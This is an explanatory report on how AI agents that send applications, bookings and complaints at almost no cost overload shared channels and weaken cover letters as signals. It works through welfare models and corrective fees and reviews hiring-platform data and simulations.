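# AI agents and overloaded shared channels: measuring the congestion and repairing it

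## Why errands that each make sense can overload a shared channel

A job advert, a restaurant's booking page, a council's complaints line and a stranger's email inbox are all shared channels, which many people use to reach a receiver who has limited time or a limited number of places. The effort of writing a letter or filling in a form used to help keep these channels usable. AI agents now do much of that work for almost nothing. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (software that reads and writes text on instruction) that carries out tasks for a person, from drafting a letter to using websites on its own. An errand can make sense for each person who delegates it and still make the channel worse for everybody, including them.

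A job seeker might give an agent her CV in the evening and find in the morning that it has sent 200 applications, each with a letter tailored to the employer. Resumly advertises a service that finds jobs, adapts the CV to each one and applies "while you sleep", though its advertising is not evidence of how well the service works.

Suppose her town has 1,000 job seekers and 1,000 vacancies, everyone used to send ten applications, and employers pick at random. Each vacancy drew ten applications, so each person could expect one offer. If she alone sends 200, she can expect about eighteen offers. Her neighbours notice and do the same. Now each vacancy draws 200 applications and everyone is back to expecting one offer, but employers have twenty times as much to read. At five minutes an application, that is nearly seventeen hours per vacancy, up from fifty minutes. A person who returns to ten applications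 while the others keep sending 200 can expect only a twentieth of an offer, so nobody has a reason to cut back alone. Real employers do not pick at random, and a wider pool may contain a better candidate, so whether there is a loss depends on whether the employer can still find that candidate.

The job seeker is the sender, the person on whose behalf something is submitted, and the employer is the receiver. Each application is a submission, as is a booking attempt, a request, a complaint or a message. Friction is the time, effort or money that a submission takes, whether or not anyone designed it as a barrier. A congestion externality is the burden that one more submission puts on the receiver and other senders, and that its own sender does not bear. Each of the job seeker's 200 applications takes five minutes of somebody's day and makes the other applications a little harder to find, but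 she has no reason to consider either effect.

### What friction used to do

Friction limited volume, showed who was serious, and slowed the race for scarce places, though hardly anyone thought of it as useful. Agents weaken all three effects. A channel can then fail because there is too much to process, because the receiver can no longer tell from submissions who is serious, or because places go to whoever is fastest.

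The easiest effect to see is that volume rises when submitting becomes easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) starts from a simple model in which people submit when the benefit they expect outweighs the trouble of submitting. Individuals often behave otherwise, but the model tends to describe whole populations well. The effect can occur without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. The trouble of filing also kept vexatious litigants, who file one meritless claim after another, each of which they are entitled to file, rare enough for courts to deal with case by case. Load can also grow when the number of submissions stays the same. If agents make the average complaint three times as long, the complaints office has more to read, and a limit on the number of complaints will not help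 it.

The loss of information is harder to spot. A tailored letter used to be a costly signal, an act that informs the receiver because it is harder or less worthwhile for unsuitable senders. Spending an hour on a letter to one employer was more worthwhile for somebody who wanted that job and had a chance of getting it than for somebody applying everywhere. When an agent writes the letter in seconds, it may well be better written, but the employer learns less from it. Even if the number of applicants stays at forty, an employer who receives forty equally polished letters has lost a way of telling them apart.

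Agents' speed also affects who gets served. Suppose a restaurant releases twenty tables at midnight. When everybody clicked by hand, sleep and slow typing spread the tables around haphazardly. An agent can watch the page all night and take a cancellation within a second. The restaurant still seats twenty parties, so its own figures look normal, but different people get to eat there, and those who lose out leave no record beyond some failed attempts.

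Email spam is the obvious precedent. One more message costs a spammer almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even if hardly anyone answers, and recipients have to do the sorting. Filters kept email usable, though some genuine messages were lost. They would help an employer less. Spam filters work because most spam comes from senders the recipient doesn't want to hear from at all, but the agent's application comes from a real person who may be right for the job. An employer who discards everything that looks machine-written will discard good candidates too.

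### Cheaper transactions, and why they may not add up

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the economics. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs, the costs of using a market, explain much of how firms and economies organise themselves. These costs come mostly from the human labour of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Agents can potentially do this kind of work at very low marginal cost.

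People use agents for the outcome, so they will use one where it decides better than they would, and also where it decides about as well, or even somewhat worse, for far less effort. The second case matters most for shared channels. An application slightly weaker than the one a person would have written is still worth sending if it takes no effort. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents lead people to attempt things they would never have tried, because agents lower the threshold for what is worth doing, and that an agent can persist through repeated failures and keep watch for much longer than a person would.

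Each of those choices can be rational and the collective result still poor. Shahidi and colleagues give three conditions that make this particularly likely: agents impose burdens on one another, they reflect their users' wishes imperfectly, or one side of the market knows more than the other. Their example of the first is that when customised cover letters become easy to produce, employers receive more applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. They make a similar point about posts, direct messages and offers to buy. People may reasonably ask their agents to produce these in bulk, but these acts were valuable partly because they served as signals.

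The chapter's claim about how far this has already happened changed between versions. The September 2025 draft by Shahidi and colleagues stated that easier applications had "led to excessive congestion in the labor market", while the later text says they "may flood employers". The later wording seems safer, since the chapter argues from incentives and does not measure congestion. The chapter also lists large gains, including easier search and shoppers who are harder to mislead with advertising, and it leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, similarly leave open whether agents that search on people's behalf will produce enough congestion to erase the gains from easier search.

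Congestion is familiar to economists. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets in which language models make the choices, cites Alvin Roth's 2008 account of market design, where congestion is one of three failures that a marketplace must manage. It also cites earlier work on matching platforms, which found that too many applications destroy welfare and that limiting or redirecting them restores it. Agents change how much effort it takes to send each additional request.

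### Agents that draft and agents that act

*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's published comment on the chapter, separates an agent that assists with a task from one that transacts for the person. Rothschild is mainly concerned with agents that misread their users, which does more harm once the agent can commit money. The distinction also matters for congestion. An agent that only drafts a letter still leaves the person to find the advert, log in and press send. Removing the writing is enough to spoil the letter as a signal, and it raises volume where writing was the main obstacle. In a race for tables, however, an agent generally has to make the booking itself to win.

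Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 recent surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. In almost all of them, people had a language model write the text and did the rest by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. However, they could only include cases where someone had noticed AI use and reported it. Long, fluent letters are easier to notice than an agent filling in a form, so the researchers may have missed some agents.

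Surveys show a similar pattern. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults about AI for the research group Epoch AI. Half had used an AI service in the past week. Of those users, 59% (roughly 30% of all adults) had at some time used AI to write or edit text, and 9% (roughly 4 or 5% of all adults) had used a system that completed tasks autonomously. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), from April, found slightly lower figures for drafting. It reported that 24% of American adults had used AI to draft or proofread something and 20% had used it to write an email to someone, while 52% would not consider using it to write one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of adults did not use chatbots.

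The 4 or 5% is little comfort to someone who runs a channel, because it is a share of people and the load on the channel depends on how many submissions they send. If one applicant in twenty sends 200 applications and the other nineteen send ten each, the one sends more than the nineteen put together. The figure could also overstate the load, since a person who once let an agent complete some task may never have used one to apply for a job. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found little evidence of any kind on the prevalence of agents with tools for taking action.

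The line between drafting and acting is also less firm than the survey questions suggest. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, found that AI seldom does most of a task. The share was 10% even among people who design software, where this was most common. Yet workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. A person who glances at a letter before sending it is formally in charge of it but does little to slow it down. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the median chat session producing a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of exchange, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code, its product for longer autonomous work. The requests were similar, but people handed over more in Claude Code because the product made it natural to do so.

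*The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates that agents could take over at least part of 35.2% of the world's working time but could do only 2.5% from start to finish. Even the 2.5% matters for shared channels, because the tasks an agent can complete are mostly those that take a human about twelve minutes. The index covers occupations, not private errands, but many forms, bookings and short complaints take about that long.

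People's reluctance to let AI act for them may slow adoption for a while. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, presented everyday scenarios to adults who had already used AI and found that they preferred bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps oversight or the final say. Participants who expected to save money wanted more automation. Having the final say protects the sender from a bad purchase but does much less for the receiver, because the sender can approve a batch of 200 applications with one click.

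### When more submissions are good news

A rise in submissions may also mean that a channel has started to work, because friction kept out serious requests as well as frivolous ones. Schmitz and colleagues draw on research that divides the burdens of dealing with government into learning the rules, complying with them and coping with the psychological strain of repeated contact. Agents can lighten all three. Some governments know that these burdens keep people from using services, yet tolerate them or even maintain them on purpose. On this view, the channel was failing when it received few submissions, and the higher volume reflects people's needs more accurately. Schmitz and colleagues also say that more demand is not harmful in itself, but becomes a problem when an agency cannot meet it.

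Much of the disagreement is about whom friction kept out. The costly-signal argument depends on friction having mostly deterred people with weaker claims. That is plausible for a tailored letter to one employer, but much less so for a disability benefit, where the person with the best claim may be ill, short of time or bad at forms. A receiver can partly check this by comparing the share of complaints that reviewers uphold before and after volume rises. If complaints double and the share stays the same, the paperwork was keeping out real grievances. If the share falls sharply, the paperwork was screening out some weak complaints. Reviewers need to judge a sample carefully for this check, because overloaded reviewers wrongly uphold some complaints and wrongly reject others.

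Rothschild argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they assist or replace, but often compare them with near-omniscient ideals instead. Similarly, a crowded complaints line should be compared with the line as it was before agents used it, including everyone who gave up on it then.

Even valid complaints lengthen the queue, so a person with an urgent one waits longer. But because the new complaints are valid, there is a stronger case for adding capacity than for deterring submissions.

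### Fraud and contests

Congestion often occurs alongside fraud. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how a single remote job posting was followed by AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam. One way to separate the two problems is to ask whether a single such submission would still do harm. An impersonator would, while AI-written applications from real candidates become a burden only when there are many of them. Congestion can make fraud easier, since a tired recruiter with 200 letters to read is easier to fool, but a channel that verified every sender's identity could still be overloaded by honest submissions.

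The other related problem is a contest in which rivals only outspend one another. If every candidate for a fixed number of places pays for coaching, the ranking may come out the same. The waste is the candidates' spending, not the examiners' time, because there are no more scripts to mark than before. Cheap agents could reduce that waste by giving everyone the same polish for free. But the spending could also shift to the agents themselves. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the transaction. The race for restaurant tables involves both a spending contest and congestion. Diners compete by paying for faster agents, and automated checks slow the booking page for everyone. A bigger server would handle the checks but would not reduce the spending.

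## Calculating what one more submission costs other people

A single job advert can show how to calculate the burden one more submission puts on other people. The figures are invented, and anyone who runs a channel can replace them with their own.

### One job, before and after agents

Suppose a job is worth V = $1,000 more to whoever gets it than their next-best option. There are n applicants with equal chances, so each has an expected gain of V/n before the cost of applying. Applying costs each of them c, including the value of their time. Reading each application costs the employer r = $2, for four minutes of work at $30 an hour.

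The employer also gains from having a choice. If applicants' worth to the employer ranges evenly from nothing to $10,000, the best of n applicants is worth 10,000·n/(n+1) on average. That is $5,000 with one applicant, $9,000 with nine and $9,900 with ninety-nine, so early applicants add a lot and later ones very little. Total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains minus everyone's costs, is

W = V + 10,000·n/(n+1) − n(c + r)

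If nobody limits applications, people keep applying until the expected value of an application, V/n, falls to the cost of sending it, c. In this state, known as open entry, the number of applicants is n = V/c. If V is $1,000, 50 people apply when an application costs $20, and 1,000 apply when an agent cuts that cost to $1.

| | Cost to apply | Applicants | Employer's gain from choosing | Spent on applying | Spent on reading | Total welfare |
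|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry, before agents | $20 | 50 | $9,804 | $1,000 | $100 | $9,704 |
| Best number, before agents | $20 | 20 | $9,524 | $400 | $40 | $10,084 |
| Open entry, with agents | $1 | 1,000 | $9,990 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $7,990 |
| Best number, with agents | $1 | 56 | $9,825 | $56 | $112 | $10,657 |

Under open entry, applicants as a group gain nothing, with or without agents. Whether 50 people spend $20 each without agents or 1,000 spend $1 each with them, they spend $1,000 in total competing for a job worth $1,000. The employer bears the whole effect of the change, gaining $186 from the wider choice of applicants but paying $1,900 more to read the applications.

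One more applicant is worth having as long as the improvement in the employer's choice covers the cost of writing and reading the application. Going from n applicants to n+1 improves the choice by 10,000/((n+1)(n+2)), so the best n solves

10,000/((n+1)(n+2)) = c + r

The number of applicants worth having is about 20 when applying costs $20 and about 56 when it costs $1. (A 57th applicant would add two cents.) So when the cost of applying falls by 95%, the number who apply rises twentyfold, but the number worth having less than triples.

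A fee can close that gap. Entry stops at 56 if applying costs V/56, or $17.86. The agent accounts for $1 of that, so the fee is about $16.86. Welfare is then about $10,657. That sum leaves out the fee because it only transfers money, about $944 in all, from applicants to whoever collects it.

Agents therefore raise the best achievable result from $10,084 to $10,657, because good matches now take less work. Without a rule, however, they lower the result from $9,704 to $7,990, so the loss from having no rule grows from $380 to $2,667.

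Charging a fee produces more welfare than demanding the same value in effort. The employer could also bring the number of applicants back to 56 with a tedious form that takes $16.86 worth of effort and that no agent can fill in. Welfare would then be about $9,713, almost what it was before agents, because applicants would spend the $944 as effort on the form, and nobody would receive it.

### What the fee is made of

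Suppose 55 people have applied for a job and a 56th is deciding whether to apply. Her expected gain is $17.86, but it comes entirely from the other 55 applicants, because one person gets the job either way and each of their chances drops from 1 in 55 to 1 in 56. The employer spends $2 reading her application and gains about $3.13 from a better choice of applicant. Her application therefore costs other people a net $17.86 + $2 − $3.13, or $16.72 when calculated from unrounded figures.

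A corrective fee, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, equals that cost. The figure differs slightly from $16.86 only because the number of applicants must be whole, so any fee from about $16.55 to $16.86 leaves 56 people applying. *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, by Horton and Vasserman, describes the same gap between an application's value to the job-seeker and its value to everyone, including the employer.

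Rival applicants bear most of the cost of one more application when there are few applicants, but the employer bears most of it when there are many. The thousandth applicant takes $1 worth of chances from the others, costs the employer $2 in reading, and improves the employer's choice by a cent. She therefore costs other people $2.99, about two-thirds of which is the reading.

Someone who measures the harm during a flood will therefore arrive at $2.99 and set the fee far too low. That fee would still achieve 83% of the possible improvement, cutting the field to 250 applicants and bringing welfare to about $10,210. A $2 fee, equal to the reading cost alone, would leave 333 applicants and achieve about three-quarters of the possible improvement. The employer can calculate the $2 fee without knowing what the job is worth to anybody. Shahidi and colleagues see the same reasoning in a service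 from the web company Cloudflare that lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages.

A receiver can also set a fee based on how much it can read. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) derives such a fee for economics journals, which need outside referees to report on manuscripts. Suppose authors would send 1,000 manuscripts if submission were free, the editor forwards half to referees, each forwarded manuscript needs three reports, and referees can supply 300 reports. The journal would need 1,500 reports, so it can handle only a fifth of the manuscripts, and the right fee is the amount that only a fifth of authors would pay. Fourie also counts waiting as a deterrent, so a journal that takes months to decide needs a smaller fee.

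His model also includes what happens to papers that a fee deters or a journal rejects. Many go to the next journal down, where somebody else has to referee them. The job example leaves this out because it has only one job. A fee that looks successful to the employer charging it may have partly just moved applications to other employers.

### Changing the assumptions

Total welfare falls to $7,990 only if the employer reads all 1,000 applications, which many employers would not do. Suppose this one instead reads 69 at random, stopping when reading one more would cost about as much as it could be expected to add. Total welfare is then about $9,719, which is slightly more than before agents but still below the $10,657, and 931 people have written applications that nobody opens. The sample has to be random, because reading the first 69 to arrive would make applicants race to apply first. A public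 body that must answer every complaint can't sample at all.

If the employer reads every application, the cost of reading also determines whether congestion erases the savings, the question that Hadfield and Koh left open. Under open entry, agents reduce welfare if reading an application costs more than about 20 cents and increase it if reading costs less. An employer with good screening software might already be below 20 cents, but only if the software ranks people as well as the four-minute read did.

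#### Unequal applicants

Sampling works less well when applicants differ. Suppose only 50 people are suited to the job. When applying cost $20, only they applied. Now 950 unsuited people apply as well, because their agents don't check whether they qualify. The employer has to read far more applications to find the same people. Its best option is to read about 310, which gives total welfare of about $8,750, down from the original $9,704. A fee would help by discouraging the 950, provided they know they have little chance.

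However, people's willingness to pay may have little to do with how suitable they are. Fourie's fee selects the authors who value the attempt most, and they have the best papers only if value and quality are correlated. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares fees with limits per author and shows that a fee producing the same reviewing load can also price some authors out entirely.

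Even a charge that relieves the crowding may leave many people worse off. Bhattacharya and Makiranta (2026), in *Discrete Choice under Congestion*, used the records of 25,325 applicants to Cambridge to simulate higher rents at the oversubscribed colleges. Each applicant applies through one college and has a lower chance of an offer where more people apply per place. Higher rents deter some applicants, which improves the chances of those who still apply there but crowds the other colleges. The median man lost £98.27 and the median woman gained £27.59. Random allocation was worse for everybody, because it took away the choice of college without improving anyone's chance of admission. A single welfare total, such as the $10,657, does not show who gains and who loses.

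Differences between applicants also affect how employers behave over time. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) models the American labour market and finds that firms become choosier when application costs fall. A firm that expects plenty of applicants next month has less reason to settle for one today, so vacancies stay open longer. Some workers find jobs about as fast as before, while others repeatedly fail the screening. The average American job-seeker had been unemployed for 3.2 months in the 1990s and 5.3 months by the late 2010s, and the changes were larger in sectors where online job search was more common. That pattern fits Bagga and Mann's explanation but does not rule out others. When they add AI to the model, they estimate that the loss of information in applications offsets roughly half of the fall in application costs, and that AI speeds up the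 existing trends overall.

#### What applicants and employers know

The example supposes that an employer who reads an application learns what the applicant is worth. If agents make every application equally good, the employer learns nothing from reading and, picking at random, gets an applicant worth $5,000 on average. Total welfare would fall from $9,704 to $5,000 even if the employer read nothing. This $4,704 loss is much larger than the $1,900 increase in the cost of reading, so in hiring the damage to information may matter more than the volume. Galdin and Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), isolate this loss by estimating a model of hiring on the platform Freelancer.com, then setting the cost of writing to zero while holding everything else fixed.

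Employers usually still have some information, such as qualifications and work history. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study an employer who can see these but must infer the rest from letters and take-home tasks, which some applicants can inflate much more easily than others. As skill at inflating them varies more widely, a good letter becomes weaker evidence of a good worker, and the best hiring rule for society gets closer to selecting on credentials alone. Qian and Yu would keep a small second route, in which people with weaker credentials can choose to meet a demanding standard for their letters and tasks. They assume that skill at inflating this material is unrelated to ability on the job. If AI helps weaker candidates most, as some of the studies they cite suggest, their result may not apply directly.

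They also find a version of the waste in the job example. Employers who care only about whom they hire have no reason to drop a requirement that costs them nothing, even when it no longer affects their choice. Applicants can spend nearly the full value of being hired on meeting such a requirement.

The open-entry result also depends on applicants knowing how many rivals they have. If they don't, some adverts will draw far more than V/c applicants and others far fewer. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) reports experiments on a large online job board. Showing people the number of earlier applicants steered them towards vacancies with few earlier applicants, but it also led them to send more applications overall.

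### When cheaper applications help

The agents lowered welfare in the first example, but they raise it if the job is worth only $100 more to each applicant than the next-best option and the other numbers stay the same. At a cost of $20 per application, five people apply and welfare is about $8,323. At $1, 100 people apply and welfare is about $9,701.

The best number of applicants does not depend on how much they value the job, so it is still about 20 before agents and 56 after. Five applicants were too few, because a sixth would have improved the employer's choice by $238 while costing $2 to read and reducing the value of the others' chances by about $17. The corrective fee at that point would be negative, meaning that people should have been paid to apply.

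A complaints line that once discouraged people with real grievances may have been in the same position. Volume rises twentyfold in both examples, so the line's managers need to estimate what the extra submissions are worth and what it costs to handle them.

Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024) point out in *Reducing congestion in labor markets* that job-seekers consider neither the full benefits nor the full costs of applying, so some openings in a market may attract too many applicants and others too few. In a field experiment in an online labour market, they found that some openings received far too many applications. A uniform application fee would relieve those openings, but it would also discourage people from applying to the ones with too few applicants.

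### Applying as evidence of interest

In the job example, extra applications do harm because somebody has to write and read them. Weinberg and Zou (2016), in *Signal to noise in matching markets*, left that work out of their model and still found a reason to want fewer applications. In their college admissions example, every student has a favourite college and would fit in especially well there, perhaps because of its culture or because a partner already studies there. The student knows this, but the college can't rely on the student saying so, because a clever applicant would say the same to every college. The only evidence is the application itself, which shows that the college is the student's favourite if students apply to one college each, but only that it is among ten if they apply to ten.

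In the model, students apply to their K favourite colleges, and each college ranks its applicants on a noisy impression of them. Colleges make offers to those they rank highest, students hold on to the best offer they have, and colleges that lose a student go to the next on their list. In the harshest version the impression contains no trace of fit. Solving Weinberg and Zou's equation for a large market with one place per student gives these results:

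| Applications per student | Students with a place | Students at their favourite college |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 84% | 46% |
| 10 | 97% | 29% |

More applications leave fewer students and colleges unmatched, but also produce fewer of the best matches. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the best matches matter. If a student scores one point for any place and an extra point for a place at their favourite college, the average score is 1.26 with one application each, 1.30 with three and 1.25 with ten. Three applications each was also the best number under this scoring in Weinberg and Zou's own simulation, which had 100 students and 100 single-place colleges. Colleges have the same interest in fit as students, so both sides lose when students send more than three.

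The loss is small, though, and depends on the size of the bonus. Ten applications are better than three unless a favourite place is worth at least 1.7 times as much as any other. If colleges can partly detect fit from the application, the number of favourite matches falls less as applications increase, and the best number of applications can be anywhere from one to the total number of colleges. Weinberg and Zou consider their model too simple to settle whether the common application form, which lets American students apply to many colleges at once, has helped or hurt.

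The model gives employers a reason to be cautious about relying on software to read applications. Software that read all 1,000 applications for free would remove the reading cost in the job example, but the employer would still not know which applicants particularly wanted the job.

### A simulated market in which everyone has an agent

In the job example, welfare falls by 18% when agents arrive. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a January 2026 essay by Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas on Strange Loop Canon, reports a much larger figure. It simulates a market in which customers look for contractors. The tasks range from those that are easy to describe on a form, such as mounting a television, to those that are hard to describe, such as repairing a historic staircase. Each customer has six hidden weights for how much different qualities in a contractor matter. A match forms only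 if it is good enough for both sides, and its value is how well the contractor's qualities fit the customer's weights, minus the cost of searching.

Krishnan and Imas first varied how the platform learned what customers wanted and how it paired them with contractors. Customers either filled in a standard form or described their wishes in their own words for a language model to interpret. They then either messaged contractors one after another or let the platform propose a shortlist. Free text interpreted by the model led to better matches in every case. Most of the gain came from the model's ability to interpret untidy text, and follow-up questions added little. Better information also made matching by the platform more attractive, especially where each message took up a lot of attention.

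Krishnan and Imas then gave more and more customers an agent that wrote to contractors on its own. When every customer used one, contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Finally, they introduced prices so that agents could show how strongly their customers wanted a match. Prices recovered most of the lost welfare. Krishnan and Imas attribute this partly to fewer contacts, because customers and contractors no longer all have to message one another.

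If contractors had kept answering as many requests as before, five times the volume would have cut the response rate from 48% to about 10%. The rate fell to 2%, which means they answered far fewer requests in total, roughly ten for every 48 they used to answer. This drop may be realistic, since sorting takes time that could go into answering, but its size depends on how the simulation represents the effect of a crowded inbox. The essay does not state how many customers and contractors there were, how much an inbox could handle or how the price was set.

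A simulation like this can show that plausible rules are enough for individually useful agents to cause a collective loss, and that prices can reverse most of that loss under the same rules. It can't show how large the loss would be on a real platform, where contractors could add filters and customers could give up or go elsewhere. It also can't show how prices would work among people with unequal incomes, whose offers reflect what they can afford as well as what they want. Simulated losses are still theoretical, so Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* goes too far when it cites the 88% figure and concludes that the simulations "suggest the concern is not theoretical". A second simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), gives the general concern some support, since agents there did worse as the market grew and a quick reply counted for more than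 a good offer.

Overload looked milder in a small community that used real agents. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a month-long gathering in Northern California with 239 agents that could negotiate introductions for their users. The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections but showed people only 572, and in 147 cases the people involved began chatting. The agents held 11,593 negotiations, most of which ended within two exchanges, so software did most of the sorting before anyone had to pay attention. Some people were still overloaded. After one talk, four or five people messaged the same participant to ask for a meeting, and arranging the meetings became a burden in itself. The organisers had no comparable village without agents, so their figures do not measure congestion. But the village had a filter between agents and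 people, and adding one could change the result of a simulation that sends every request straight to an inbox.

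## Measuring what AI-written applications have done to hiring

AI-written applications can harm employers by increasing the number of applications and by making them less informative. These harms need separate measurements, because counting applications measures only the first. Counts are easier to find than measures of lost information, but most come from companies that sell software for managing applications.

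### How many more applications

The median filled job now attracts 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026). Past the Bots sells résumé checks to job seekers. It takes the figure from Workday's October report (2026); Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Competition rose by 27% in financial services and 40% in technology and media, while the time to fill a job stayed around 60 days.

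Official US statistics cover openings and hires but not applications, so the other recent counts also come from software sellers. iCIMS (2025) publishes the number of applicants per opening, and Employ publishes the number of applications per job, which HR Dive (2026) reported.

| Publisher | What it counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Median applicants per filled job | 69 (2026) | 58 (2025) |
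| Employ | Average applications per job | 257.6 (2025) | 207.2 (2024) |
| iCIMS | Average applicants per opening | 31 (April 2026) | 33 (October 2025) |

The levels are not comparable, because these companies have different customers and count different things. Even Workday's figures vary widely with the definition. In the first half of 2024, Workday processed 173 million applications for 19 million requisitions, or employers' internal requests to hire (Workday, 2024). That is only about nine applications per requisition, perhaps because many requisitions never lead to an outside hire.

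The trends also differ. Employ's figure rose 24% in a year, while the iCIMS figure fell slightly over six months. In April 2026, iCIMS recorded 15% more openings but 10% fewer applications than in March 2025.

The measured increase in applications can also depend on the denominator, even within one company's data. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* advertises that each recruiter handles 93% more applications than in 2021. It adds that recruiting teams are 14% smaller, each recruiter manages 40% more open jobs, and hiring is 30% lower. If all these percentages describe the same customers, applications rose 66% in total, 38% per open job and 137% per hire.

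### AI or a weak job market?

Applications per hire rise whenever employers hire fewer people, even if nobody applies more often. If employers had filled 16% fewer jobs while job seekers sent the same number of applications, a ratio of 58 would still have risen to 69.

Hiring has been weak. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that American job openings fell to 7.08 million in August and that monthly hiring was close to a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) found that its customers had completed fewer hires each year since 2022, while applicant numbers had surged since 2021. In Britain, *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) also describes a slowdown in recruitment. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, iCIMS data in Recruiting Headlines' *Employers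 Prioritize ‘Efficiency’ in Hiring Plans* show that applications rose 11%, openings 13% and hires 1%. Applications per opening therefore fell by about 2%, while applications per hire rose by 10%.

Applications per job seeker would better measure the effect of making it easier to apply, because a shortage of jobs does not automatically raise that figure. The 30% in Burleigh's headline comes from Dan Shapero, chief executive of LinkedIn, which sells an AI hiring assistant. He compared job seekers' applications with those before the pandemic. Burleigh also cites the employment platform Simplify, where people sent an average of 45 applications a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024. But people who keep getting rejected also apply more, with or without AI. Workday found that 84% of job seekers used AI tools in their search, but this does not show that AI made them apply more, since someone can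 use AI to write only as many applications as before.

An employer or job board could separate the effect of AI writing help from that of a weak job market by comparing adverts that require a tailored letter with adverts that accept a CV alone. A weak job market should raise applications to both. AI writing help should mostly raise applications to adverts that require a letter, although an agent that fills in forms would also make it easier to apply to those that accept a CV alone.

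*Making Talk Cheap*, by Galdin and Silbert, covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 on Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for short remote jobs. The average job drew 28.9 applications before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 62.7 afterwards. The number of these jobs posted per day fell by only about 4%, so a shortage of jobs explains little of the increase. Most of it came from a 46% rise in the number of applicants, and each applicant also sent 23% more applications.

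That still doesn't prove AI is the cause, since workers could have turned to freelancing because they had lost other work. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found no large rise in applications when Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, perhaps because the platform limits how many bids each member can submit.

Galdin and Silbert use the platform's click records to estimate which applications an employer considered, based on what the employer clicked on, whom they messaged and how far down the list they went. Employers considered about 12 applications per job in the earlier period and 17 in the later one, while the number they passed over rose from about 17 to 45. Most of the additional applications were therefore probably never read.

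### What a tailored letter used to reveal

To measure the loss of information, Galdin and Silbert needed a score for cover letters that meant the same thing before and after language models. Training software to recognise letters that had won jobs would not have produced one, because which letters win jobs depends on what employers believe about letters at the time.

They had a language model grade each letter on nine questions, giving zero, one or two points for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the advert, understood the goal of the task and shown initiative. The other four covered general qualities, namely relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double:

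score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

The score runs from 0 to 18. A letter almost identical to another by the same worker got no tailoring points. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, the average letter scored 5.2, close to the 5.1 that a perfectly polished letter with no tailoring would score. Letters later written with the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9.

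Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation better (about three points) raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. This was a considerable advantage, since the average bid was around $149 and a letter usually took less than two minutes to write. The estimate controls for the bid, the worker's reputation on the platform, their country and how soon they applied. Tailoring mattered much more than polish. In separate estimates, a one-standard-deviation improvement was worth about $27 for tailoring and about $7 for the letter's general qualities.

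The letter was informative because it reflected effort. A given worker's letters scored higher when they took longer to write, and workers who spent longer on their application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Each extra point in a letter's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of that rating.

After March 2024, one standard deviation of the score was worth $14.85, 42% less than before. That percentage understates the change because scores had also become more spread out, and the value of a single point fell from about $9 to about $3. The paper's estimates show that employers still paid something for tailored letters, although its abstract suggests that they stopped altogether. Among 1,659 later hires, however, the score no longer predicted a five-star job, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a connection as strong as the earlier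 one. Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter. Among letters written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

Employers could still tell letters apart, since the scores varied more than before. The differences had just stopped meaning much.

### Simulating hiring without the signal

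These comparisons cannot show who lost work as a result, because language models also changed the jobs and the workers' productivity. Galdin and Silbert therefore use a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers choose, which they fitted to data from before ChatGPT.

In the model, each worker knows their ability and their cost, which is roughly the lowest payment they would accept for the job. They choose a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. More effort produces a better letter on average, and that effort is easier for more able workers. The employer sees each worker's bid, letter and facts such as reputation, uses them to guess the worker's ability, and then hires whoever offers the best value or hires nobody.

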